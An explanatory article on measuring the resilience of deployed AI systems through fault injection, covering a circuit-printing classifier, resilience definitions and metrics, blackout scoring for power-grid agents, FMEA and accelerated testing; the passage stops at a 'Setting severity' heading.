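# Measuring the resilience of AI systems by injecting faults into data, processing pipelines and infrastructure

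## What resilience means for a deployed AI system

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults under controlled conditions and record what happens. For an AI system in daily use, the aim is to measure how far performance falls when a sensor breaks, the incoming data change or a computer goes offline, and how long the system takes to return to normal. Resilience usually means performing well on both measures, though the word has many competing definitions. The field borrows its terms from several older branches of engineering, where their definitions sometimes differ.

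### A factory classifier and its three layers

Aerosol jet printing makes electronic circuits by spraying a fine mist of ink onto a surface. *FAIR* (Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that checks the quality of these circuits. During printing, sensors record two gas flows, the electric current, and the nozzle's vibration and position along two axes. A neural network uses these signals to label each circuit as conforming or nonconforming. The network runs on several small computers near the machines, called fog nodes, which can be as small as a Raspberry Pi. A central cloud server assigns their work and collects the results.

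Faults can occur in any of three layers. The data layer consists of the sensor readings and other inputs that reach the AI system. A gas-flow sensor might stick and keep sending the same value when the flow changes. The pipeline layer consists of the preprocessing steps, the models and the arithmetic that runs them. A neural network's parameters can degenerate until it outputs absurdly large numbers or no valid number at all. The cyber-physical layer consists of the computers, networks, outside services and physical equipment that the other two layers depend on. A fog node can overheat and stop, so that the verdicts on its circuits arrive late or not at all.

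A dead computer is easy to notice, but a stuck sensor may go undetected for weeks because the classifier keeps returning well-formed, plausible results.

Zeng and colleagues use "cyber-physical layer" to mean the computing nodes and the links between them. In a wider usage, a cyber-physical system is one whose software acts on the world. *Cyber-Physical Systems, a new formal paradigm to model redundancy and resiliency* (2018) lists mechanical actuation among the abilities of such a system's components, and *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) defines such a system by its control over physical parts. The term covers both senses here, since a robot arm can jam and a server can crash. When software controls equipment, its outputs change the physical conditions that its next inputs measure, so one bad reading can lead an AI agent that reroutes power on an electricity grid to make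 bad decisions for an hour. The circuit classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so a bad reading makes it mislabel only one circuit.

Systems outside factories have the same layers. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and calls tools, such as a search engine, to carry it out. Its data layer contains the user's messages and the documents it retrieves. Its pipeline layer contains the model and the surrounding code, and its cyber-physical layer contains the servers that run the model and the search engine.

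### From hazard to failure

A hazard is any condition that can degrade an AI system, such as a failed sensor, data that no longer resemble the training data, or an unavailable computer. Engineers describe what happens next using terms from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

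The fault in the stuck gas-flow sensor is a cracked solder joint that freezes its output at 50 units. While the true flow is also 50, the fault is dormant because no value is wrong. When an operator raises the flow to 60, the sensor's output still holds 50, which is now an error. The sensor fails once that wrong value leaves it.

The chain then repeats one level up, where the sensor's failure is an external fault for the classifier. The wrong reading is an error in the classifier's memory, and it passes through the preprocessing steps into the network. The classifier may still reach the right verdict from its other signals, in which case it has not failed. If the verdict is wrong, the classifier has failed, and the defective circuit now on its way to a customer is a fault at the level of the factory.

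Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a tester has to draw it before injecting anything. The tester also has to choose where to intervene in the chain from fault to error to failure. Cutting a sensor's wire injects a fault. Overwriting the sensor's readings in a data file injects an error directly, which takes less work and is much easier to repeat, but doesn't test any alarm that the sensor's own electronics might raise. Avižienis and colleagues call both methods fault injection.

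They also separate detected errors, which trigger a message or signal, from latent errors, which do not. A latent error that reaches the output unnoticed produces a silent failure, meaning a wrong verdict with no warning. They call a period of incorrect service an outage and the return to correct service a restoration.

This vocabulary fits machine learning imperfectly. A classifier mislabels some circuits even when no hazard is present, so a single wrong label cannot prove that an injected fault had any effect. The tester has to compare the results with a baseline, which is the same system's performance on the same tasks with no hazard. The word "error" is also ambiguous. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, points out that the word has a separate meaning in machine-learning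 theory. In phrases such as "error rate" or "prediction error", it refers to how often, or how far, a model's outputs differ from the truth, not to a corrupted internal state.

### Robustness and resilience

Suppose two factories run the same kind of classifier, each checking 600 circuits an hour. Both normally label 95% of circuits correctly, and in both a stuck sensor lowers accuracy to 80%. In the first factory, a monitoring program detects the flat signal and within ten minutes switches to a spare model that is equally accurate without that sensor. In the second, nobody notices until a technician's inspection twelve hours later. The fault causes about 15 extra labeling errors in the first factory and about 1,080 in the second.

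Robustness is how well performance holds up while a hazard is present. A test that recorded only how far performance dropped would give both factories the same score. Resilience is the ability to withstand a hazard, adapt to it and recover from it, so it also depends on time and repair, and the factories differ greatly in it. Wang, Jin and Kang (2025), in *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*, define resilience in nearly these words. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that relieve congestion on a power grid, ties resilience to the size and duration of the drop.

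The first factory adapted: it recovered with its sensor still broken. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) distinguishes adaptation from robustness by whether the system had to change. When a base station fails, a robust phone network keeps its users connected through redundant links, while an adaptable one reroutes traffic afterwards to restore the lost coverage.

Many authors use "resilience" and "robustness" differently. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the literature and found very large differences, with some papers using resilience to mean only robustness to attacks or injected faults. Avižienis and colleagues treat resilience as a synonym of fault tolerance, which means avoiding failures when faults are present, and define robustness as dependability against external faults in particular.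 Delseny and colleagues also equate resilience with fault tolerance. In their account, robustness widens the range of inputs that a machine-learning component can handle, and resilience is the ability of the rest of the system to keep a failure from spreading when the component fails outside that range.

Dependability researchers often start from a definition of resilience that the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie coined in 2008, which Dacier quotes as the "persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes". It does not mention recovery. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has several definitions. One includes the ability to "withstand and recover rapidly from disruption", while another requires only that a system "maintain required capability in the face of adversity". A draft from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2024), defines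 resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity" and mentions quick recovery only in a note. The final standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts*, was published in June 2026.

Definitions of robustness agree more closely. *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online systems engineering handbook, gives three. One is the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

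Papers disagree in substance, not just wording, about whether robustness is part of resilience or a separate property. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* lists it as one of four components, alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025) calls it a precursor and says the two have different aims, since designing for resilience means accepting that something unforeseen will get through rather than trying to prevent every failure. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error, treats the two as separable. A team may cope well with constant noise yet fail to recover from an unusual starting position, often because it seldom met such positions in training. Other teams recover from a variety of bad starts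 but fail under small, constant disturbances.

Calling that last team "resilient but non-robust" makes sense only if resilience means recovery alone. On the wider definition, the team is weak in one part of resilience. Under either definition, a good score for holding up does not guarantee a good recovery, or the other way round, so anyone who reads that a system is "resilient" should check whether its testers timed a recovery.

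### Why accuracy on clean data is a poor guide

The most familiar measure of a classifier is its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples that the developers kept out of training but usually gathered under the same conditions. When every sensor is working, such a test may not distinguish a network that relies almost entirely on one gas-flow signal from one that relies on all the signals. Both may score 95%, but the first will lose more accuracy if the gas-flow sensor sticks.

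Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* that accuracy measures performance only on the test data used, not on a wider range of data or over time. Even when nothing breaks, a fixed model slowly goes out of date as the conditions its data describes change. A single accuracy score also cannot show whether a system recovers from a fault. The score often comes from running the model alone on a developer's machine, so the failure of a fog node in the factory would not affect it.

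A single overall robustness score would be little improvement on accuracy. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, argue that overall robustness is generally too broad to measure, and that testers have to define it against specific conditions. Fog and heavy rain, for example, matter a great deal to a driverless train but hardly at all to a vehicle used only inside a factory. The choice of hazards therefore depends on the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions it is designed to work in, and a claim of robustness has to list those hazards to have a definite meaning.

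### Where the practice comes from

Deliberate fault injection is primarily a technique of dependable computing, a field in which designers build in spare components in case others fail. A backup that switches on only when the main unit fails can be tested only by making the main unit fail. In 1980 two professional bodies set up a joint committee to agree on terms for the field, and its work led to the 2004 vocabulary of fault, error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe using fault injection to check that protective mechanisms work and to estimate their coverage, meaning how likely they are to deal with a fault when one occurs. They also describe dependability benchmarks, which measure how a computer behaves in the presence of faults and let buyers compare rival systems.

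The attention to recovery comes more from the study of infrastructure. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) traces "resilience" to the Latin *resilire*, to jump back, and describes calls to shift thinking about power grids and similar networks from blocking every threat to reacting well to disruption. According to one document Strigini discusses, laying redundant power cables counts as resilience, but burying cables to protect them from hurricanes may not. Fraunhofer's *System Resilience* cites a similar definition from MCEER, an American centre for earthquake engineering, which describes resilience as reducing the chances of a shock, absorbing it if it comes, and recovering quickly.

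Infrastructure engineers draw resilience as a performance curve, a plot of the service delivered before, during and after a shock. A storm appears as a dip, whose depth and width can be read from the plot. Zeng and colleagues took their measures for AI systems from such curves. Moskalenko and colleagues follow a 2012 US National Academy report on natural disasters, which places a preparation stage before the dip and an adaptation stage after it, in which the system changes to cope better with the next shock.

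Machine-learning researchers developed a similar test, the corruption benchmark. It takes a standard set of test examples, often photographs, and damages copies of them with noise, blur or artificial fog at several fixed levels of severity. The researcher runs the same model on every copy and records how accuracy falls as severity increases. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks, similarly describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance when inputs or operating circumstances vary. Corruption benchmarks are easy to run and to repeat exactly. But they measure only robustness, not recovery, because each example is tested separately and no fault occurs at a particular moment or gets repaired.

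Moskalenko and colleagues found that researchers very rarely examined more than one resilience property of an AI system at a time. Some measured how well a system absorbed a disturbance but not how fast it recovered, while a study of adaptation to changing data compared algorithms only by their speed of recovery. The circuit-printing experiment of Zeng and colleagues, which injects hazards at all three layers, is one attempt to measure both absorption and recovery.

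## Defining failure and choosing a resilience measure

Before drawing a performance curve for an AI system, a tester has to decide what the system is for, which metric measures how well it does that, and how often to record the metric. The tester also has to decide how low the metric can fall before the system counts as failed, and what value to assume it would have had without the hazard. These choices can change which of two systems appears more resilient.

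### Choices that come before any formula

The intended function is not always obvious. In 2017 the Oroville Dam in California nearly collapsed. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) plots several curves for the event. The resilience scores depended on whether the dam's function was defined as storing water or releasing it, and on the period the curve covered.

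The circuit classifier also has two jobs, stopping defective circuits and letting good ones through. If a stuck sensor makes it reject every circuit, it still stops every defect, so a measure that counted only missed defects would show no harm. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) describes the same problem in people who make decisions with AI advice. Someone who ignores all advice avoids being misled but gets no benefit when the advice is right. In one of the experiments Liu analysed, on judging art, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Liu therefore wants testers to report benefit under normal conditions alongside performance under stress.

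The tester next chooses a performance measure. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications and found three kinds. Availability is how much of the system is working, productivity is how much service it delivers, and quality is how good that service is. For the circuit-printing system, these could be the number of fog nodes running, the number of circuits checked per hour and the share of labels that are correct. A dead node lowers availability and perhaps productivity, while a stuck sensor lowers only quality. Availability is the most common measure in the infrastructure literature, but a tester who used it for an AI system would miss every silent failure.

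Recording performance more often shows changes sooner but makes the measurements noisier. At 600 circuits an hour, a one-minute sample contains ten circuits. A classifier that is right 95% of the time will, by chance, get at least two of ten wrong about five times an hour, so its curve will drop to 80% or below with nothing broken. Ten-minute samples of 100 circuits almost never drop that low by chance, but they are too coarse to time a failure that lasts only ten minutes. Zeng and colleagues had this timing problem because they recorded performance only when a computer finished a task, which took 360 seconds on average. The failure and the start of the repair therefore fell at the same moment on their curve.

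Calculating accuracy also requires the right answers, which for these circuits come from measuring electrical resistance. A tester can measure every circuit in an experiment, but a factory that did so would hardly need the classifier. In daily production, the curve would therefore have to rely on spot checks, which would make it even noisier.

The tester then chooses a minimum acceptable level of performance, which Zeng and colleagues set at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A failure begins when performance falls below that level and ends when it returns. The level should reflect the consequences of failure, such as how many defective circuits a customer will tolerate. The tester should also set it before the experiment, because anyone who has already seen the performance curve can pick a level that most of the dips stay above.

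Recovery may need a separate rule, because a noisy curve can cross the same threshold many times. Liu counts a person as recovered only after a sustained return to a preset level, which was 90% of baseline in an experiment with chess players. Poulin and Kane cite a public-transport study that used 95% of normal daily ridership.

The last choice is the baseline, which should vary over time if the undisturbed system's performance would. A fixed number, such as the 95% accuracy that the classifier achieved last month, is simpler. But if the factory prints more difficult circuits at night, accuracy will fall every evening with no hazard present, and testers using a fixed baseline would count that drop as damage. Infrastructure engineers have to estimate a varying baseline from past traffic or electricity demand, but software testers can often measure it directly by feeding the same inputs to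 an undamaged copy of the system.

Poulin and Kane note that the hazard may also change the demand for the service. An evacuation reduces the demand for water, so a damaged water system can meet a larger share of demand while delivering less water. Similarly, if half the users of a failing chatbot give up and leave, the share of requests it answers may stay high. Poulin and Kane recommend publishing the raw numbers alongside the ratios.

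A very low baseline makes any ratio unstable. If a person answers only 10% of questions correctly before the AI advice deteriorates, one or two lucky guesses can double the score afterwards. For this reason, Liu calculated individual ratios in the chess experiment only for players with a baseline of at least 0.30. Measures of recovery also need a baseline. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports that AI agents carrying out physical tasks had an average recovery effort of 36.3 when testers disturbed them and 11.6 when they did not. About a third of the recovery effort under disturbance was therefore normal for these agents.

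Liu argues that a resilience score means little without the details of the test that produced it. A score of 0.8 should come with the function, the baseline, the challenge and the period of observation, as well as measurements that help explain the response, such as how often people accepted the AI's advice.

### Five families of measure

Whole curves are hard to compare, so testers usually reduce each one to a few numbers. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts these numbers into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates. Poulin and Kane add thresholds. Magnitudes are often ratios to a baseline. Each type of number leaves out information that another type would include.

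The two factories described earlier illustrate the differences. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% in both, but the drop lasted ten minutes in the fast factory and twelve hours in the slow one.

A ratio compares performance under the hazard with the baseline. It is 80/95, or 0.84, for both factories because it ignores how long the failure lasts. The choice of ratio can also make the same drop look mild or severe. The error rate rises from 5% to 20%, which gives a degradation ratio (error under the hazard divided by error at baseline) of 4. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute level of service. In a comparison of road traffic mentioned by Poulin and Kane, Los Angeles proved more resilient to disruption than Jacksonville but had worse everyday delays, so a commuter might still prefer Jacksonville.

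Duration distinguishes the two factories but does not measure depth. A drop of one percentage point for twelve hours scores the same as a drop to random guessing for twelve hours. Papers also differ on when recovery time begins. *Causal resilience curves* measures it from the lowest point of the curve, while others measure it from the start of the disruption. If a system never fully recovers, its recovery time is undefined. Poulin and Kane note that testers can avoid this problem by timing the return to a stated level, as the public-transport study did.

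An area measure combines depth and time by taking the area between the baseline and the curve, which represents the total performance lost. Here, that area corresponds to the extra labeling errors counted earlier, about 15 and 1,080. Poulin and Kane found area measures to be the most widely used family, but very different failures can have the same area. Four hours at 50% accuracy would also produce 1,080 extra errors, although a classifier with that accuracy on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss.

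Some testers divide the area by the length of the observation period to get an average, which then depends heavily on that length. The slow factory keeps 0.84 of its normal accuracy over the twelve hours of its failure, but 0.997 over a 30-day month containing the same failure. Lengthening the period can bring the score of any system that eventually recovers arbitrarily close to perfect.

A rate describes how steeply performance falls or recovers, but leaves out any time the system spent at its lowest point before recovery began. Rates suit power grids and water networks, where crews restore service gradually. They suit AI systems less well, because a switch to a spare model restores accuracy in one jump. Sampling alone would change the measured rate of the fast factory's 15-point recovery from 15 points a minute with one-minute samples to 1.5 points a minute with ten-minute samples.

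A threshold measure records only whether performance stayed above a minimum, or recovered within a time limit. It is easy to understand and suits contracts and safety rules, but it does not distinguish a system that barely passed from one that the hazard hardly affected. Poulin and Kane cite a traffic simulation in which a threshold measure and an area measure led to different recommendations about the same system.

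A simpler kind of measure for language-model agents counts recoveries. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of tests and metrics, lists one called multi-step task resilience, which is the number of tasks in which the agent recovered from its own early errors or from ambiguities, divided by the total number of multi-step tasks. The measure does not account for time, so an agent that recovers after one extra step scores the same as one that needs fifty. An agent that never makes a mistake or meets an ambiguity scores zero, because it has nothing to recover from. Dividing by the number of tasks in which something went wrong would avoid that, but the flawless agent would then have no score.

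Most of these measures also depend on where the tester marks the start and end of the failure. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) trains programs on data from simulated wireless networks to find these points automatically, then tests them on a simulated airport in severe weather. The queues of aircraft built up gradually, and the programs marked the start of the failure too late. For one of the best programs, the resulting error in the total loss averaged only 1.7%, because little performance is lost early in a slow decline. The error was 8.2% for the duration of the degraded state and 9.6% for the average share of performance retained. The last error was the largest because the program left out the early period, when performance was still high.

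Fault injection removes part of this uncertainty because the tester knows exactly when the hazard began. The tester still has to judge from the curve when performance started to drop and when it recovered.

Poulin and Kane warn against calculating resilience measures from the single typical curve that testers often produce by averaging many runs. Suppose that accuracy falls from 95% to 50% for ten minutes in each of ten runs, but at a different time in each. The averaged curve shows a dip of 4.5 points lasting 100 minutes. The area of the dip is right, but its depth and duration match none of the runs, and the averaged curve never crosses a threshold that every run crossed. It is safer to calculate the measure for each run and then report how the results vary.

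### The four measures of Zeng and colleagues

Zeng and colleagues propose measures that use three moments on the performance curve. At t1, performance falls below the minimum acceptable level. At t2, repair begins, after the failure has been detected and its cause diagnosed. At t3, performance is back at the minimum level.

Failure duration is t3 − t1. Recovery efficiency is (t3 − t2)/(t3 − t1), the share of that duration spent on repair. Performance retention is the average performance between t1 and t3. Restoration rate is the performance over a period after t3 divided by the performance over an equally long period before t1. The authors consider a shorter failure duration and higher values of the other three measures better.

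In this example, the minimum level is 0.75 and a classifier's normal performance is 0.90. A hazard lowers its performance to 0.50. Detection and diagnosis take 100 seconds. Repair takes another 100 seconds, during which performance is 0.60. Performance then settles at 0.85. The table compares this case with two worse ones, one in which repair takes 900 seconds and another in which detection takes 900 seconds.

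| Measure | Better when | Original case | Slow repair (900 s) | Slow detection (900 s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure duration | lower | 200 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |
| Recovery efficiency | higher | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Performance retention | higher | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Restoration rate | higher | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With the slow repair, the classifier spends five times as long below the acceptable level, yet its recovery efficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The score rises because a longer repair takes up a larger share of the failure. Cutting the repair from 100 seconds to 50 would lower the score to 0.33. Using detection time as the numerator instead would make the score rise with slower detection, and no ratio of two parts of the same failure can show how long either part took.

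The coarse sampling mentioned above worsens this problem because it can make t1 and t2 coincide. The formula then gives 1, the best possible score, however long the repair takes. Zeng and colleagues therefore omitted recovery efficiency from their results and reported only the other three measures.

Reporting detection time (t2 − t1) and repair time (t3 − t2) separately is better. The three cases then have detection and repair times of 100 and 100 seconds, 100 and 900 seconds, and 900 and 100 seconds. Engineers can also use these times to decide what to fix. A system with a long detection time needs better monitoring, while one with a long repair time needs a spare model or a faster way to switch to it.

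Performance retention has a milder version of the same problem. It rises from 0.55 to 0.59 with the slow repair, because the classifier spends a larger share of the failure at 0.60 and a smaller share at 0.50. The averaging stops as soon as the failure ends, so recovering early doesn't improve the score. Poulin and Kane advise against tying the observation period to points on the curve in this way. Averaging over a fixed 1,200 seconds from the start of the failure gives the three cases scores of 0.80, 0.63 and 0.57, with the original case clearly the highest.

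The dependence on a threshold causes a different problem. A classifier that falls from 0.90 to 0.76 and stays there for a month never crosses the minimum level of 0.75, so it has no t1 and none of the four measures can score it, although they can score one that dips to 0.74 for ten seconds. The measures also ignore how long a system withstands a hazard before failing, so a system that fails at once can get the same score as one that lasts an hour under the same hazard.

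Missing scores can also distort an average. Suppose that in ten tests, five hazards cause failures of 60 seconds and five cause failures of 600 seconds, so the average failure duration is 330 seconds. Engineers then improve the system so that the five milder hazards no longer push it below the minimum. Only the long failures remain in the average, so the score worsens to 600 seconds despite the improvement.

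To avoid this, a tester can measure every run for the same length of time from the start of the hazard, whether or not performance crosses the threshold. Each run then has a deepest drop and a total loss. The tester can separately report how many runs crossed the threshold and how many of those had recovered by the end of the observation period.

### When the hazard ends the run

Some failures leave no later performance to measure. For example, a blackout in a simulated electricity grid usually ends the simulation, so the performance curve stops there. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, the power-grid paper by Tjhay and colleagues mentioned earlier, shows how this can affect resilience measures.

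The study used Grid2Op, software that simulates the operation of electricity grids, to model a grid with 14 buses, the points where power lines, generators and consumers connect. An AI agent, trained by trial and error, had to relieve congestion by keeping the lines from carrying too much power. The researchers ran 35 episodes with three kinds of perturbation, covering both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. One was a learned adversary, a second AI system trained to find perturbations that harm the agent. All three altered only the information the agent received, not the grid itself.

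The researchers measured robustness by how long the agent kept the grid running and how much reward (the score it had learned to maximize) it lost. To measure resilience, they calculated the area of each period of degraded performance, its degradation time (how long performance took to fall) and its restoration time (how long performance took to recover). They expressed the area per 1,000 simulation steps to compare runs of different lengths.

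Unexpectedly, more frequent perturbations did not always do more damage. At five increasing rates of perturbation, the area per 1,000 steps was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78, so the highest rate produced about half the loss of the second lowest. With only 35 episodes, chance may explain part of this pattern.

The learned adversary cut the agent's survival to less than 30% of normal, yet it produced the fewest recorded degradations per 1,000 steps. Judging resilience by the frequency of degradations alone would therefore suggest that the agent coped better with this adversary than with any other perturbation, despite the severe drop in survival.

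These results are compatible because the second measure covers only the time before the blackout. Suppose an agent has to run a grid for 1,000 steps. Under a mild perturbation, it lasts all 1,000 steps and has five dips in performance. Under a strong attack, it has one dip, recovers, and then loses the grid at step 250. That is four dips per 1,000 steps, a better score than under the mild perturbation. The calculation leaves out the remaining 750 steps, when the grid delivered no power.

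Area measures have the same gap, but a tester can close it by counting performance as zero from the blackout to the planned end of the run. If normal performance is 1 and each dip adds 20 units of lost performance, the mild perturbation totals 100 units. The strong attack totals 770, with 20 from its one dip and 750 from the blackout, so it now correctly measures as the more damaging of the two.

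Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, because patients may die during a trial. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining what a trial measures, distinguishes two approaches. A "while-alive" measure uses only what happened before death. Degradations per 1,000 steps survived is a measure of this kind. A composite measure counts death itself as a bad outcome. In the guide's example, covid-19 patients who die early may spend fewer days on a ventilator, so a treatment that killed patients could appear to reduce the need for ventilation. Counting days alive without a ventilator avoids this mistake.

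While-alive measures are useful to an engineer who wants to know how an agent behaves between blackouts, provided that the survival figures appear alongside them. The contradiction came to light because Tjhay and colleagues reported survival as well.

Another medical method, the win ratio, doesn't require assigning a numerical weight to death. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* describes how it compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other. Each pair is compared on the more important outcome first, and on the next outcome only if they tie. For grid agents, a tester could compare survival first and the number of degradations second. The result depends heavily on the chosen order, but few people would consider a dip in a power grid's performance worse than a blackout.

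The organizers of a series of competitions for grid-operating AI agents have tried several ways to score blackouts. In the first, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), an agent that let the grid collapse scored zero for the whole scenario. That rule makes survival essential, but it scores a collapse in the first hour the same as one in the last. A later competition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), charged the agent the current market price for all the electricity it had yet to supply, so an early blackout cost more than a late one. The charge was also far larger than any other cost, so an agent that survived a scenario always beat one that did not.

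The 2026 competition still penalizes blackouts, but its score combines that penalty with the cost of running the grid and the share of renewable energy used. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that its controller scored 64.39 out of a possible 100 and completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test. The grid therefore failed in 19 scenarios, which nobody could work out from the score alone.

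## Choosing hazards, setting their severity and designing the experiment

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, such as a minimum acceptable accuracy; an operating envelope, including the system's intended users, expected inputs and tools; and evidence from tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. "Our classifier is 95% accurate" has no definition of failure or operating envelope. A more useful claim would be that accuracy stays above 75% on two named inks while any one sensor is stuck, with the test results attached.

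Their programme adapts methods that engineers use for machines. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, test it near its operating limits, monitor it in service and log every failure with its cause and fix. Retraining a model or changing a prompt counts as a repair. After a repair, engineers retest the affected parts because results from the old configuration may no longer apply.

The envelope may be the hardest part to write for a language-model agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an agent's operating conditions shift as the surrounding software, data and users change. Even a rough envelope is useful. The system should withstand hazards inside it, and hazards just outside it show how the system fails and whether anyone would notice.

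### Building the hazard list

Past incidents are a natural starting point for choosing which faults to inject. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, wanted to test agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and software tools. They used a language model to classify 57,240 bug reports and proposed code changes from public projects. About 14,800 described failures, and in 70% of those the tool returned an explicit error message. The rest included wrong values, malformed outputs, long delays and calls that never returned.

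Such records are biased towards failures that people notice and can reproduce. In the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues derived, 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed them. A half-second network glitch or a wrong answer that nobody catches rarely leads to a bug report. The researchers therefore treat their mix as a stress test and don't claim it matches the rate of failures in service.

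A list of hazards that covers only the model would also miss many causes of failure. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) cites an analysis of 705 user-reported failures of open language models. Faults in the environment and infrastructure caused 45.7% of them.

Maintenance logs can record how long the equipment ran, which incident reports usually omit. Suppose a factory with 40 printers replaced eight stuck gas-flow sensors in two years. That is eight faults in 80 printer-years, or one per ten printer-years. The true rate may be higher, since the log omits any stuck sensor that nobody found.

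Neither kind of record contains failures that have yet to happen. To anticipate those, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a bottom-up analysis of component failures and their impact. An engineer takes one component at a time, asks how it could fail and traces the consequences. The traditional method also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. In FMEA, "severity" means the seriousness of a failure's effect, not the strength of an injected hazard.

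A row for the stuck sensor, turned on its side, might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | Gas-flow sensor |
| Failure mode | Sends the same value when the flow changes |
| Cause | Cracked solder joint |
| Effect | Classifier mislabels circuits, and some defective ones reach customers |
| Detection signal | Reading stays flat after an operator changes the flow |
| Current control | Technician's periodic inspection |
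| Seriousness of effect | 7 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 |

The row already contains most of a test plan. The tester freezes the sensor's reading, changes the true flow (otherwise the fault stays dormant), counts the mislabeled circuits and measures how long the fault goes unnoticed.

The scores are less reliable than the rest of the row. A frequent nuisance with scores of 3, 7 and 8 would also get 168, although few managers would consider it as serious as shipping defective circuits. Engineers may also score the same failure differently. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to reduce this subjectivity by calculating the scores with machine learning, but lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness of language models too. It is safer to test every failure with a very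 serious effect, whatever its risk priority number.

Pan and colleagues' summary table for AI systems lists causes, detection signals and controls for failures such as drifting data, corrupted memory and unsafe actions, but leaves out the scores. For a failed tool, the causes include timeouts and changed interfaces, the signals include a spike in tool errors, and the controls include a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a tool that keeps failing.

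An engineer who goes through components one at a time can miss failures that arise between them. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed. The engineer therefore needs to add rows for the connections between components, including those between software and people.

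*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that few developers do any of this for machine-learning products. Hong, Timperley and Kästner attribute this to the labor involved and the need for experienced safety engineers, and propose that language models draft parts of the analysis for people to check. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that AI researchers have borrowed FMEA and similar methods without the unwritten knowledge of when to apply them and what their results mean.

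### Three ways to accelerate a test

If a sensor sticks only once every ten printer-years, a tester can't just wait for it to happen. Reliability engineers use accelerated tests to shorten such waits. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds, following *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), which Hong co-wrote.

Use-rate acceleration means running the system more. Failures will usually appear sooner in a self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day than in one that covers 20. The circuit classifier could process a month of recorded signals (432,000 circuits) in far less than a month. Input-data acceleration makes the inputs harder, for example by adding noise or by testing face recognition on identical twins. Environment acceleration worsens the conditions around the system, such as the weather for a car or the reliability of the tools an agent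 calls.

Results from tests at a higher use rate are the easiest to convert to normal service. If failures depend only on the number of circuits, ten failures in 432,000 recorded circuits imply about ten in an ordinary month. Results from harder inputs or environments need a statistical model to relate them to normal conditions. The tester cannot work out the error rate at the usual noise from a single result, such as 8% at ten times that noise. This takes results at several noise levels, and even then the fitted curve may miss a sudden change in the error rate.

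*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* also gives a formula that connects fault injection to failures in service:

failure rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ

Here λ is how often a hazard occurs and p is the probability that it causes a failure. Maintenance logs can supply λ, and fault injection can measure p. The factory with 40 printers has about four stuck sensors a year. If half of the injected sensor faults push accuracy below the minimum, the factory can expect two such failures a year. If fog nodes also crash 50 times a year and 2% of crashes cause a failure, the total rises to three. This sum covers only the listed hazards and doesn't allow for hazards that overlap.

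### Setting severity

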